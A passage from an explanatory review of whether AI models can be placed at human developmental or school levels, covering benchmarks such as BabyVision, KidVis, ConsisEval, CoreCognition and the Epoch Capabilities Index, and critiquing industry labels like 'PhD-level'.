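A small model's apparent level can depend heavily on how the tester words the instructions. Before the main comparison, Tan and colleagues tried various prompts on several small models. One with 0.8 billion parameters scored between 28% and 57% on math and between 48% and 84% on vocabulary, depending on the prompt. Asking models of this size to reason step by step often lowered their scores because they ran out of space before giving an answer. The main comparison used one short prompt for nearly all models, which treats them equally but may understate what some of them can do.

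Prompting hardly improved performance on mental rotation. One model reached 62.7%, but this was not reliably better than chance once the researchers allowed for its preference for certain answer positions. Three models with special training in spatial reasoning did no better. Those trials covered models with up to 8 billion parameters, so a better prompt might still help GPT 5.3. The researchers also reduced every picture to 512 by 512 pixels, and later work on other visual tests suggests that picture size can matter a lot.

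### Picture puzzles

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 388 picture puzzles that need little language or knowledge. The test-taker must work out, for example, which shadow belongs to a figure, where a tangled line ends, or how many blocks are in a stack. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, solved 49.7% of the puzzles. GPT-5.2 solved 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14.2%. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%.

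The comparison with children uses a much smaller test. Twenty children at each of ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, had a 45-minute class period to do 20 of the puzzles. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds.

On a test of 20 items, 20 points is four items. If Gemini can solve about half of all such puzzles, a different selection of 20 could easily move its score by ten points, and the children's scores would move too. Chen and colleagues also say Gemini's 49.7% is behind six-year-olds, but that figure is for all 388 items, and no child took all 388. The gap between Gemini and adults is well established, but placing Gemini between the ages of three and six is only a rough estimate.

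The name BabyVision also makes the puzzles sound easier than some of them are. The benchmark draws on textbooks for children under 12 as well as tests of visual development. The adults failed 22% of the items on unfolding a cube and 20% of those on finding two identical figures. A model could fail many such items and still see as well as a three-year-old.

Nobody has published children's pass rates for the full set, so their order of difficulty is unknown. The adults' results allow a rough check across the 22 types of puzzle. The rank correlation between the adults' accuracy and Gemini's is about 0.3, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero, partly because the adults made no mistakes on nine of the types. Individual types can be far out of order. The adults did better at counting blocks (100%) than at unfolding a cube (78%), while Gemini did worse (20.5% compared with 41.7%).

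Chen and colleagues say that models have an inverted profile, in which abilities that people acquire late are stronger than those they acquire early. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with pictures. No child could reach that score, yet Gemini failed half of these puzzles. The contrast with adults is enough to show that its profile is very unlike a person's. Showing that the profile is inverted also requires evidence that children can solve the puzzles Gemini fails, which comes from the 20-item test.

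### A baseline of three children

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can see as well as a six-year-old. It has 50 multiple-choice items for each of ten tasks, such as reading a clock, tracing a path and finding a hidden shape. Of the 20 models tested, GPT-5 scored highest at 67.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.5%. The children tested averaged 95.3%.

These were only three children, aged six or seven. That is enough to show that the puzzles can be solved at that age, but too few to establish what is typical. Wang and colleagues also don't report each child's score or how they chose the children. The 28-point gap is large enough that GPT-5 probably did worse than most six-year-olds would on this test. But without results from younger children, we can't say whether it performed like a typical four-year-old or unlike children of any age.

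Wang and colleagues grouped the tasks into six visual abilities, and the scores for each ability are more informative than the total. Children scored between 93.8% and 96.4% on these abilities, while GPT-5 scored from 48% on visual tracking to 82% on visual memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made no mistakes on the LEVANTE math items, scored 50.7% on visual tracking. However, the children's scores were so close to perfect that they barely rank the abilities by difficulty, which leaves little basis for counting inversions.

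Wang and colleagues also report that larger models were not always better. In their clearest example, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 36.3%, while one with 8 billion scored 38.6%. On 500 items, a difference that small could easily be chance. In LEVANTE, larger models generally did better, except on mental rotation.

### Later scores on BabyVision

By late 2026, some models did much better on BabyVision, mainly when they could view the pictures differently. A vision-language model divides a picture into small patches and turns them into tokens, the units it also uses to process text. A detail much smaller than a patch, such as a narrow gap between two lines, may be lost. Enlarging the picture spreads the detail over more patches without adding any information.

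Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ResVision*, a paper dated November 2026, used this in two ways. Before the model sees a picture, their program measures how much fine detail it contains and enlarges or shrinks it accordingly. The model can then ask for a close-up of any region, up to a limit of four calls, and receives the close-up together with the whole picture. These are the percentages of BabyVision items that four newer models passed:

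| Model | Original picture | Resized | Original with close-ups | Resized, close-ups shown with the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 55.1 | 74.1 | 59.4 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47.2 | 70.9 | 56.6 | 77.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.5 | 60.1 | 51.6 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5 | 48.5 | 42.6 | 59.4 |

With the original pictures, the best of the four models scored only about five points above Gemini's January result. None of the four comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so another model may have scored higher by then without resizing. Resizing the pictures alone added 15 to 24 points. Resizing doesn't help with the reasoning, so a large share of the earlier failures must have come from how the models took in the pictures.

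The amount of reasoning also affected the score. With resizing and close-ups, Kimi-K3 scored 58.1% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.8% at its highest, so any age we gave it would depend on a setting that the user may be able to change.

These numbers warrant some caution because Zhan and colleagues tested their own method, and they had used 50 BabyVision pictures to study how models lose track of where a close-up fits in the whole picture. Scores also rose far more on BabyVision than on most of the other tests. Resizing and close-ups together added an average of 3.9 points across 29 tests, compared with about 27 on BabyVision. Enlarging pictures clearly helps with puzzles that depend on fine detail, but it doesn't make the models better at every visual task.

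Training on similar puzzles had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,400 new puzzles of the same general kinds. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on tracking lines and paths fell slightly.

### When a tool does part of the work

An age label compares a model with children who worked under particular conditions, so whether a tool makes the comparison unfair depends on what those children could do. A child can hold a page closer, study one corner and then look at the whole page again. A model has roughly the same freedom if the picture is enlarged and it can ask for close-ups. Without this help, it may fail a puzzle because it never received detail that the child could see. The higher score with this help is arguably the fairer one to compare with a child's.

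Other tools replace the ability that the item is meant to test. The system that Zhan and colleagues built also lets a model look up the exact color value of a point in the picture. To decide which of two patches is slightly darker, the model could then compare two numbers, while a child has to judge by eye.

A model that can write and run Python code could solve a maze by converting the picture into a grid of walls and openings and using a standard search program to find the route. The pass would show that the system can solve mazes and that it can program, which people usually learn much later, but not that the model can follow a line by eye. We expect a child who can trace a path through a maze to be able to follow a cable across a cluttered floor, because both tasks use much the same ability. A program written for clean black-and-white mazes may be useless for the cable.

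Chen and colleagues note that people often solve such puzzles by tracing or marking the picture, so they adapted 280 of the items for AI systems that produce images and asked the systems to draw their answers. The best system passed 18.3% of the items and solved none of the mazes. Being able to draw therefore doesn't help a test taker that can't see where the line should go.

Which score to use depends on what someone wants to know. A company that will run a model with code and close-ups needs the score with those tools, whatever the children had. To say that a model sees like a six-year-old, a tester should either allow it only the kinds of help the six-year-olds had or give the children the same tools and collect new norms. The ConceptNet result had the same problem on a small scale, because the IQ of 100 was for ConceptNet together with the color routine that the Chicago researchers wrote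 for it. A tester can avoid much of the confusion by reporting the score with and without each tool, along with the reasoning setting.

Even with both scores, we can't match Kimi-K3's 80.8% to an age. To do that, a tester would have to give the model the 20 puzzles that the children took, or give children the full set. Zhan and colleagues also report only the model's total score on BabyVision, so we don't know whether its remaining failures are mostly on unfolding cubes, which many adults got wrong, or on counting blocks, where the adults made no mistakes.

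## Finding out why a model departs from the order

Most of the reasons children share an order of difficulty don't apply to a language model. It doesn't mature or go through school in order. Most of its training consists of predicting words in a mixture of texts, where a nursery rhyme may come right after a medical paper. Strong models tend to beat weak ones on most tests, but this doesn't determine which items are harder.

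Even if a model departs from the assumed order of difficulty, when it solves a hard problem by working through an easier one, it should be able to solve the easier one alone.

### When the hard problem contains the easy one

In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this with ConsisEval, a set of 732 pairs of problems. In each pair, the hard problem requires all the steps or knowledge that the easy one does, and more. In one easy problem, John has two houses with three bedrooms each, and the model must find the number of bedrooms. In the hard version, each bedroom also has two windows, and the model must find the number of windows.

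The easy problems were 298 school mathematics problems, 164 programming problems and 270 instructions with a single checkable requirement, such as a word limit, all taken from public collections. GPT-4 drafted several harder versions of each problem, and human annotators picked the best one and corrected it where necessary.

Yang and colleagues define a model's consistency score as the probability that it solves an easy problem, given that it has solved the harder partner. If $P(a_i)$ and $P(b_i)$ are its chances of solving the easy and the hard problem of pair $i$ in separate runs, the score is

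$$CS = \frac{\sum_i P(a_i)\,P(b_i)}{\sum_i P(b_i)}$$

The score is an average of the model's chances of solving the easy problems, with more weight on those whose harder partners it usually solves. Suppose a model always solves both problems in one pair, but in another pair it solves the easy problem half the time and never solves the hard one. Its accuracy on the easy problems is 75%, but its consistency score is 100%, because it never solves the hard problem in the pair where it sometimes fails the easy one.

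GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2%. The table gives its results by subject, along with those of a weaker model.

| Model and subject | Hard problems solved | Easy problems solved | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, programming | 80.8% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, instructions | 74.4% | 84.2% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, mathematics | 23.2% | 70.5% | 83.7% |
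| Llama 2 70B, programming | 20.7% | 34.5% | 74.7% |

If solving the hard problem were unrelated to solving the easy one, the consistency score would equal the accuracy on easy problems. It was higher for all 19 models in all three subjects, so containment seems to affect models. The difference is 40 points for Llama 2 in programming. It is less than one point for GPT-4 Turbo in mathematics, but that model's accuracy on easy problems was already near the maximum.

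Yang and colleagues also estimated the highest score each model could have reached at the same overall accuracy. In programming, GPT-4 Turbo's limit was about 93.0%. Its actual score is only a third of the way from 85.5% to that limit, while Llama 2 70B's is about four fifths of the way through its own range. So a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's successes follow the order more closely.

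A model can score below 100% because of random slips, even if it can do every step of the hard problems it solves. It solves the easy and hard problems in separate runs, so if it slips at random on 5% of the easy ones, it scores 95%. Careless people would lose points in the same way. Yang and colleagues put the theoretical human score at 100%, ignoring carelessness, but they tested no people, so we don't know whether 92.2% is unusually low.

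Better evidence comes from pairs where the model solves the hard problem more often than the easy one. Yang and colleagues looked at such pairs in mathematics and found that GPT-4 had made five kinds of mistake on the easy problems:

- It went on to an unnecessary step after reaching the right answer, because the problem included a detail it didn't need.
- It used the figure for Thursday where it had correctly planned to use the one for Tuesday.
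- It took "cost of travel" to mean the cost of the tickets.
- It counted the starting day as day 1 instead of day 0.
- It made an error in solving an equation.

A person who knows the mathematics could make any of these mistakes, so they look more like slips and misreadings than missing abilities. Some of the pairs may also be in the wrong order by chance. To save money on commercial models, Yang and colleagues collected a fixed minimum number of answers per problem and stopped there if at least one was right, which gives only a rough estimate of each probability. They say the deeper reasons for the failures remain unclear. The newest models they tested date from early 2024, so the 92.2% describes models from that period or earlier, not current ones.

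### Do late abilities depend on early ones?

Children's later abilities may also depend more loosely on earlier ones. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, give the example of a child who is prepared for more abstract arithmetic by learning that spreading out a row of coins doesn't change how many there are. They argue that language models lack such foundations, and that this may be why a small change in a task can make a model fail. They admit that the argument assumes some similarity between models and people, but a machine might develop the same advanced ability in a different way.

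*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looked for this dependence in 230 models that take pictures as well as text. Its benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions on 12 abilities, each assigned to a stage of development based on Piaget's theory. The stages used here are, in order, sensorimotor (infancy), concrete operational and formal operational. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for nine of the abilities.

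| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing where one object ends and another begins | Sensorimotor | 86 | 87 | 79 |
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | Sensorimotor | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Knowing that a change in appearance need not be a real change | Sensorimotor | 91 | 81 | 88 |
| Predicting how objects move and interact | Concrete | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Working out what someone else sees | Concrete | 92 | 43 | 55 |
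| Knowing that quantity survives rearrangement | Concrete | 89 | 70 | 78 |
| Working out what someone wants | Formal | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Reasoning about machines | Formal | 88 | 78 | 85 |
| Choosing and using tools | Formal | 92 | 97 | 98 |

Averaged over all the abilities in each stage, GPT-4o scored 71%, 57% and 87%, while people scored between 84% and 87% at every stage. GPT-4o's profile therefore looks partly inverted.

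CoreCognition's stages come from theory and earlier research, not from children's pass rates on its questions. Some placements are doubtful. Luo, Li and Deng, who also worked on CoreCognition, cite evidence that children can work out how something looks to another person by the age of three, but the benchmark puts this ability in the concrete operational stage, which Piaget dated from about seven. A question about a late ability can be easier than one about an early ability, because difficulty also depends on the picture and the answer options.

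The inverted profile isn't universal either. Of the 30 models with published scores for each ability, seven scored below 35% on working out what someone wants and above 54% on working out what someone sees. One of them, QVQ-72B, scored 31% on wants and 83% on seeing. Most of the other models did much better on wants than on seeing. The seven may really differ from the rest, or some of their columns in the published table may have been swapped. Anyone using those rows should check the original answers first.

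Larger models generally did better on the late abilities. Performance improved significantly less with size on seven of the nine early ones, and it got worse on working out what someone else sees. Li, Gao and colleagues suspect that larger models tend more strongly to answer from their own point of view, which here is the camera's.

The researchers also measured how strongly scores on the 12 abilities correlated across models. Several late abilities correlated strongly with one another, but six of the nine early abilities correlated only weakly with later ones. Li, Gao and colleagues conclude that the models lack the developmental scaffolding that people have.

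However, two abilities can be weakly correlated even when one depends on the other. Counting depends on telling objects apart, but the two abilities would have almost no correlation among ten-year-olds, because every ten-year-old can tell objects apart. If one ability depends on another, no test taker should have the later one without the earlier one. GPT-4o scored 85% on what people want and 43% on what they see, which is more direct evidence of such an exception than the correlations are, provided that the questions really measure those abilities.

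In the same study, however, models' scores on most of the early abilities predicted how well they did on most of 26 public benchmarks. This could mean that advanced performance depends on the early abilities, as Li, Gao and colleagues suggest. It could also mean only that some models, like some children, are better than others at many things.

### A control for shortcuts

A model can pass a question about an early ability without having that ability, by giving the usual answer for that kind of picture. To detect this, Li, Gao and colleagues made a second version of 45 of their questions, keeping the wording but changing the picture so that the right answer is reversed. For example, a tester could pair a photograph of a bridge that only seems to narrow in the distance with a picture of one that really narrows. A model that always says the bridge has the same width throughout would pass the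 first and fail the second.

Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original pictures but worse than chance on the changed ones, which suggests that they relied on the familiar answer. Others showed the opposite pattern, and most scored above chance on both versions but below people. The groups did not clearly differ in model size.

With only 45 questions, a model's score on either version has a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points, so a moderate difference between its two scores could be due to chance. The control is more useful for detecting a problem that models share than for ranking individual models. It also shows why passing an easy item does not prove that a model has the ability if the opposite answer was never correct in the test.

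### Proposed causes of an inverted profile

One explanation is that people seldom write down what they find obvious. A recipe writer may tell the cook to put a lid on the pot, but won't add that the soup is still inside. A model trained mainly on text would then have much more training data about medicine than about hidden objects. Luo, Li and Deng point out that children have such knowledge too early to have learned it from language, whereas language models learn to reason from text.

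This explanation fits GPT-4o's low score on hidden objects but not its 81% on changes in appearance, which people presumably find just as obvious. Missing information also can't be the whole problem. Adding a short description of the concept behind the question to the prompt raised average accuracy in CoreCognition by more than 6%, the largest gain from any prompt. The models must have had some of the relevant knowledge without using it, unless the description just made the question clearer.

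Loss of detail in pictures explains some failures much better, including the many on BabyVision that resizing the pictures fixed. But a model that can't see the relevant detail should score at about chance, and some models scored below chance on the changed pictures in CoreCognition. Those models must have favored the wrong answer, perhaps because they had seen many similar pictures where it was right. Both causes can contribute to the same failure, since a model that can't make out the detail may fall back on the usual answer.

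A third explanation is that developers reward models for some abilities and not others. After a model has learned from text, developers often train it further on problems whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics and programming. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, used this method on a small model and raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 64.7% to 76.2% in 43 training steps. If the gains are mostly limited to the trained subjects and closely related ones, abilities that developers never train will fall behind.

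CoreCognition offers some support for this. Li, Gao and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that had no special training in reasoning, and found no significant difference on 10 of the 12 abilities. Yet a program can check the number of blocks in a picture as easily as the answer to an equation, so performance depends partly on which checkable problems developers choose for training. Practice alone may not be enough, since training on similar puzzles improved BabyVision results only a little.

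Memorization is another cause. If a hard problem and its answer were in the training data, a model may pass it without being able to do the steps, which produces an inversion when the model fails an easier problem of the same kind. Leaked easy problems can hide inversions, because the model may pass them from memory too. Yang and colleagues warn that this may have made their consistency scores too high, since their easy problems were public. They cite OpenAI's report that 25% of the programming collection they used was in GPT-4's training data.

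The roboticist Hans Moravec offered a more general explanation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could do well at tasks people find intellectually demanding, such as playing checkers, but struggled to match a one-year-old in perception and movement. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless, despite being very complex, because our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to become good at them, while abstract reasoning is recent and we are still bad at it. This explains why human effort is a poor guide to how much computation a task needs. It is much less useful for predicting what will be difficult for a model trained on billions of examples. GPT-4o matched people at seeing where objects end, which is an old ability, and did badly at working out what someone else sees, but Moravec's explanation doesn't predict which of the two would be harder for it.

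### Human difficulty inside the model

A model that doesn't follow the human order of difficulty may still contain information about it. Lugoloobi and Russell looked for this information in the activations of 60 models, which are the numbers each layer produces as a model reads a problem. They used linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations, with the weights chosen to predict how difficult the problem is. They fitted each probe on four fifths of a set of 500 problems and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing.

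The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation with human difficulty of 0.88 on mathematics competition problems and 0.81 on programming contest problems. On school arithmetic problems, whose difficulty was estimated from language models' answers, the best correlation was 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that models represent how hard a problem is for humans more clearly than how hard it is for models.

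Differences between the problems weakened the comparison. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), the source of the difficulty ratings, uses human results for the competition problems and thousands of models' results for the arithmetic problems. The arithmetic problems may simply have been harder to rank.

A follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), fixed this by using the same competition problems for both kinds of difficulty and measuring machine difficulty by how often the model itself solved each one. Human difficulty was still easier to read from the activations. The probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

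But much of a problem's difficulty for humans can also be predicted from its wording. A simple method that used only the words in each problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty. Problems from a hard competition may use different vocabulary from those in an easy one, so a probe could rely on vocabulary rather than on how hard the problem is to solve. Some evidence suggests that the information is more general than English vocabulary. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that probes can partly predict difficulty in a language they were not trained on. However, mathematical symbols are much the same across languages, so this result doesn't fully settle the question. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe could also sort olympiad problems by their annotated difficulty, and that it placed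 elementary school problems lower.

Information in a model's activations may not affect what the model can solve. In the follow-up, the probe for the model's own success predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did. Human difficulty and the machine difficulty that the probe predicted also diverged more when the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation between them fell from about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning setting to about 0.45 at the highest.

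Part of this fall may come from how it was measured. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS only five times on each problem, and a model that passes nearly everything leaves few differences to rank, as with the saturated exam items. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will follow the human order more closely when given more time to think.

Lugoloobi and Russell also tested whether models use this information about difficulty. They shifted one small model's activations in the direction that the probe associated with easy problems. Its accuracy rose on both easy and hard problems, partly because it stopped repeating itself and wrote short programs instead. The direction therefore affects the model's behavior, but perhaps by changing how it answers rather than its estimate of difficulty.

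### Does training on hard problems help with easy ones?

If a model learned a subject the way a pupil is supposed to, practice on hard problems would also make it better at easy ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), using six collections of problems. They estimated each problem's difficulty with the Rasch model, from the answers of more than 4,000 models per collection, and split each collection into ten equal levels. They then trained models on one level at a time and measured the change in accuracy on the other nine.

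Training helped most on neighboring levels and less on levels further away. On BBH, a varied set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest problems made the models worse at easy ones. On one set of science questions, though, training had almost no effect across levels. On school arithmetic, the Qwen models improved more broadly, but the Llama models mostly did not.

These are machine difficulties, so the experiment doesn't directly show that training on problems people find hard harms performance on problems they find easy. Kordi and colleagues found almost no correlation between the machine difficulties and most human-based measures, such as school grade, expert ratings and answer length. The training sets were also small, with only 117 problems in one level of the science questions, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. A developer who trains a much larger model on millions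 of varied problems may get better transfer.

Yang and colleagues had earlier reached a more favorable result. They trained Llama 3 8B on 2,500 school mathematics problems and varied the share of hard ones, defined by the number of steps in the solution. The consistency score generally rose with the share of hard problems and was highest at 80%. The two findings are compatible because each easy problem in ConsisEval shares its content with a hard one, while problems at different levels in the later experiment may have nothing in common. Training on hard problems may therefore help with the easy steps they contain but not prevent failures on other easy problems.

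### How to diagnose a failure

Suppose a model correctly gives change from 20 coins but fails to count 13 coins in a picture. It would be very surprising for a child to succeed at the harder task and fail the easier one. Before concluding that the model can't count, a tester should rule out simpler causes.

The tester first reads the answer to rule out a marking error. If the answer is wrong, the tester runs the same item perhaps 20 more times. A model that is right 19 of those times can do the task and made a slip the first time.

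If the model keeps failing, the tester changes the format. The coins can appear in a larger picture or as a list in the text, and the question can explain that every coin counts, even if another partly covers it. A model that now succeeds can count, but has trouble with the original picture or question. That trouble matters to someone who will use the model with pictures. It also means that the two original items were not a fair test of containment, since the model could give change from a written description without seeing any coins.

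The next step is to test the model on new pictures with different numbers of coins. A model that can count and slips only 5% of the time has less than a 2% chance of failing four or more out of 20 new pictures. A model that fails that many probably lacks the ability, at least for such pictures. If it answers "thirteen" for most of them, it is giving a memorized or typical answer. This is easier to detect if the obvious answer is wrong for some of the pictures.

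| Cause | Same item again | Same item in another format | New items of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless slip | Mostly passes | Mostly passes | Mostly passes |
| Format problem | Keeps failing | Passes | Passes only in the better format |
| Memorized answer | Passes | Often passes | Fails, often by repeating the old answer |
| Missing ability | Fails or guesses | Fails or guesses | Fails or guesses |

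Causes can overlap. A model may both misread small pictures and count badly. A better picture will then raise its score, but not to the level of a child who can count. The tester arrives at "missing ability" by ruling out the other explanations, so success in a format that nobody tried could still overturn that diagnosis.

The harder item needs the same checks. If the model gives the right change for the published problem but fails when the price and number of coins are different, it probably memorized the answer. If so, it has neither ability and there is no inversion.

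## Deciding what may be said about a model

A tester who has ruled out marking errors, slips and memorized answers still has to decide how to describe the model. People in the AI industry often describe models by school level without checking the order of difficulty. One reason is that models rank in much the same order on most tests, which can look like the cumulative order that a label needs.

### The case for keeping the labels

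*From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, matches three OpenAI models to stages of schooling. It roughly equates GPT-2 (2019) with a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) with an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) with a smart high schooler. Aschenbrenner chose the first two labels by what had impressed people when the models came out. GPT-2 could put together a few plausible sentences, though it could barely count to five, and GPT-3 could tell longer stories and do very basic arithmetic. For GPT-4 he also had exam results, which showed it outscoring the vast majority of high schoolers on tests such as the SAT.

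Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar series when the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, he said that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student, and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any topic. OpenAI also promised "expert-level intelligence" in its announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025). In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used similar labels when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models had gone from smart high school student to smart college student and were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work.

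These speakers mainly want to convey how fast models are improving, and "from preschooler to high schooler in four years" does that for readers who have never seen a benchmark (a fixed set of test items for AI systems). They don't claim that models match these school levels exactly. Aschenbrenner calls such comparisons flawed but informative, and Amodei added that the frontier was a little uneven.

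Aschenbrenner also thinks that most of GPT-4's failures at things a high schooler can do come from obvious and fixable handicaps, such as a lack of tools, and that the underlying intelligence is mostly there. This is sometimes right. Many failures on the BabyVision picture puzzles disappeared when researchers enlarged the pictures. But anyone who uses a model before its developer fixes such a problem still gets the failures, so a label for that version has to account for them.

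The two series also disagree. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a high schooler, while Altman compares GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. Neither man names a test that could settle which label fits GPT-3. In an August 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, Lawfare listed his leaps of faith, starting with the high-school label for GPT-4, and noted that this label is the baseline for his argument.

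Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on the labels more than a rough description does. He expected that by 2027 models would make another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high schooler. The first jump covers about twelve years of a child's growth, but twelve years after high school a person is about thirty, and average test scores stop rising with age well before then. Thurstone made this objection to adult mental ages in 1926. Aschenbrenner's next step is therefore a PhD or an expert, which is a selected group rather than an age, and we can't tell whether the distance to it is the same.

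"PhD-level in any topic" also describes no real person. GPQA Diamond is a set of very difficult science questions with four answer options each. In two comparisons, people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered between 70% and 81% correctly. Equally qualified people from other fields scored 22%, about what they would get by guessing. A model that did well in every field would be unlike any of these people, and a model at the level of a typical PhD holder could score about as well as guessing on most of the test.

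### Why consistent rankings are not enough

A better argument for the labels is that models that do better than others on one benchmark tend to do better on other benchmarks too. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects benchmark results, calculated the rank correlation between each pair of 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.73 across all pairs and 0.68 across pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Given this pattern, it seems reasonable to speak of a model's general level, as teachers do with pupils.

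Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that certain benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and that models that far apart in age will rank the same way on almost any test. Pupils aged five to fifteen would likewise rank similarly on height and vocabulary, since older children are taller and know more words. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

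Even perfect agreement among the models would not justify a school label. The table gives invented scores for three models and a group of ten-year-olds on two benchmarks.

| | Counting objects in pictures | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 40% |
| Model B | 30% | 70% |
| Model C | 50% | 90% |
| Ten-year-olds | 95% | 5% |

C ranks first, B second and A last on both benchmarks, so the rank correlation between the benchmarks is 1. All three models also do better on algebra than on counting. The children do much better on counting than on algebra, and we can't place them anywhere among the models because they are well above C on counting and well below A on algebra.

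A correlation between benchmarks describes how similarly they rank the test takers. But a strong label, which means that the model can do what people at that level can do, requires the test items to have the same order of difficulty for models as for people.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) because no benchmark is useful for long. Early models score zero on hard benchmarks, and later models all pass easy ones. Researchers also rarely go back to test every model on every benchmark. The original data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

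The index treats a whole benchmark much as the Rasch model treats an item. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the known scores. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link the benchmarks they took.

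The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 140 should score 39% and 25%.

Epoch AI uses only models' scores to fit these numbers. A benchmark's difficulty therefore means its difficulty for models, and it would be the same if people found every benchmark on the list easy, or found them hard in the opposite order. A high index value or a good fit is not evidence for a human grade, though this is not a flaw in an index meant for comparing models.

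A single number fits the models' scores well but not perfectly. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't capture everything a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves pictures. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation among models. This sum explained about half of it. A second, much weaker pattern separated models that are good at operating computers and poor at vision from models with the reverse strengths. The five most extreme models of the first kind were all Claude models.

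The same article offers two explanations for the dominant pattern. One underlying ability may improve everything when developers increase it, or many separate abilities may all rise because customers want them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters for a label. If developers have to work on each ability separately, a model's level on the tested tasks is a poor guide to tasks that no developer has worked on, including some that every child can do. Epoch AI leans slightly toward the second explanation but says the evidence from the Claude pattern is not very strong.

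### Adding people to the index

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to make the index easier to interpret by adding groups of people as if they were models. It first removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks because their difficulty differed too much between people and models. On the remaining 30, which were mostly technical and scientific, average people had a capability of 0.55 on the original scale, skilled generalists 1.54, and experts in the relevant field 2.54, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

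The lab had kept only the benchmarks on which the human and machine orders roughly agreed, so this result can't be used as evidence that they agree in general, even though it matches the order the labels describe. When the lab included all 38 benchmarks, average people came out above both the skilled generalists and the experts.

Missing data caused much of this odd result. Researchers had mostly tested ordinary people on common-sense questions, which are easy for people but have historically been hard for models. They had mostly tested experts on difficult science. Ordinary people therefore had high scores on benchmarks the index rated as hard, with no low science scores to offset them. When the lab filled in estimates for the missing scores, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, though average people still ranked higher than the lab thought plausible. Most groups had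 only two to four real scores, so we can't tell from this experiment how far the two orders differ. But a model's apparent human level on this index does depend on which benchmarks the analyst leaves out.

Defenders of the labels could cite LEVANTE-bench, which compares models with children more directly. The order of task difficulty was closer to children's for larger models than for smaller ones. If that trend continued, future models might follow the human order closely, but even the commercial models matched children less closely than children matched one another.

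### Human working time as the order

Unlike the Epoch index, the scale from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, orders tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

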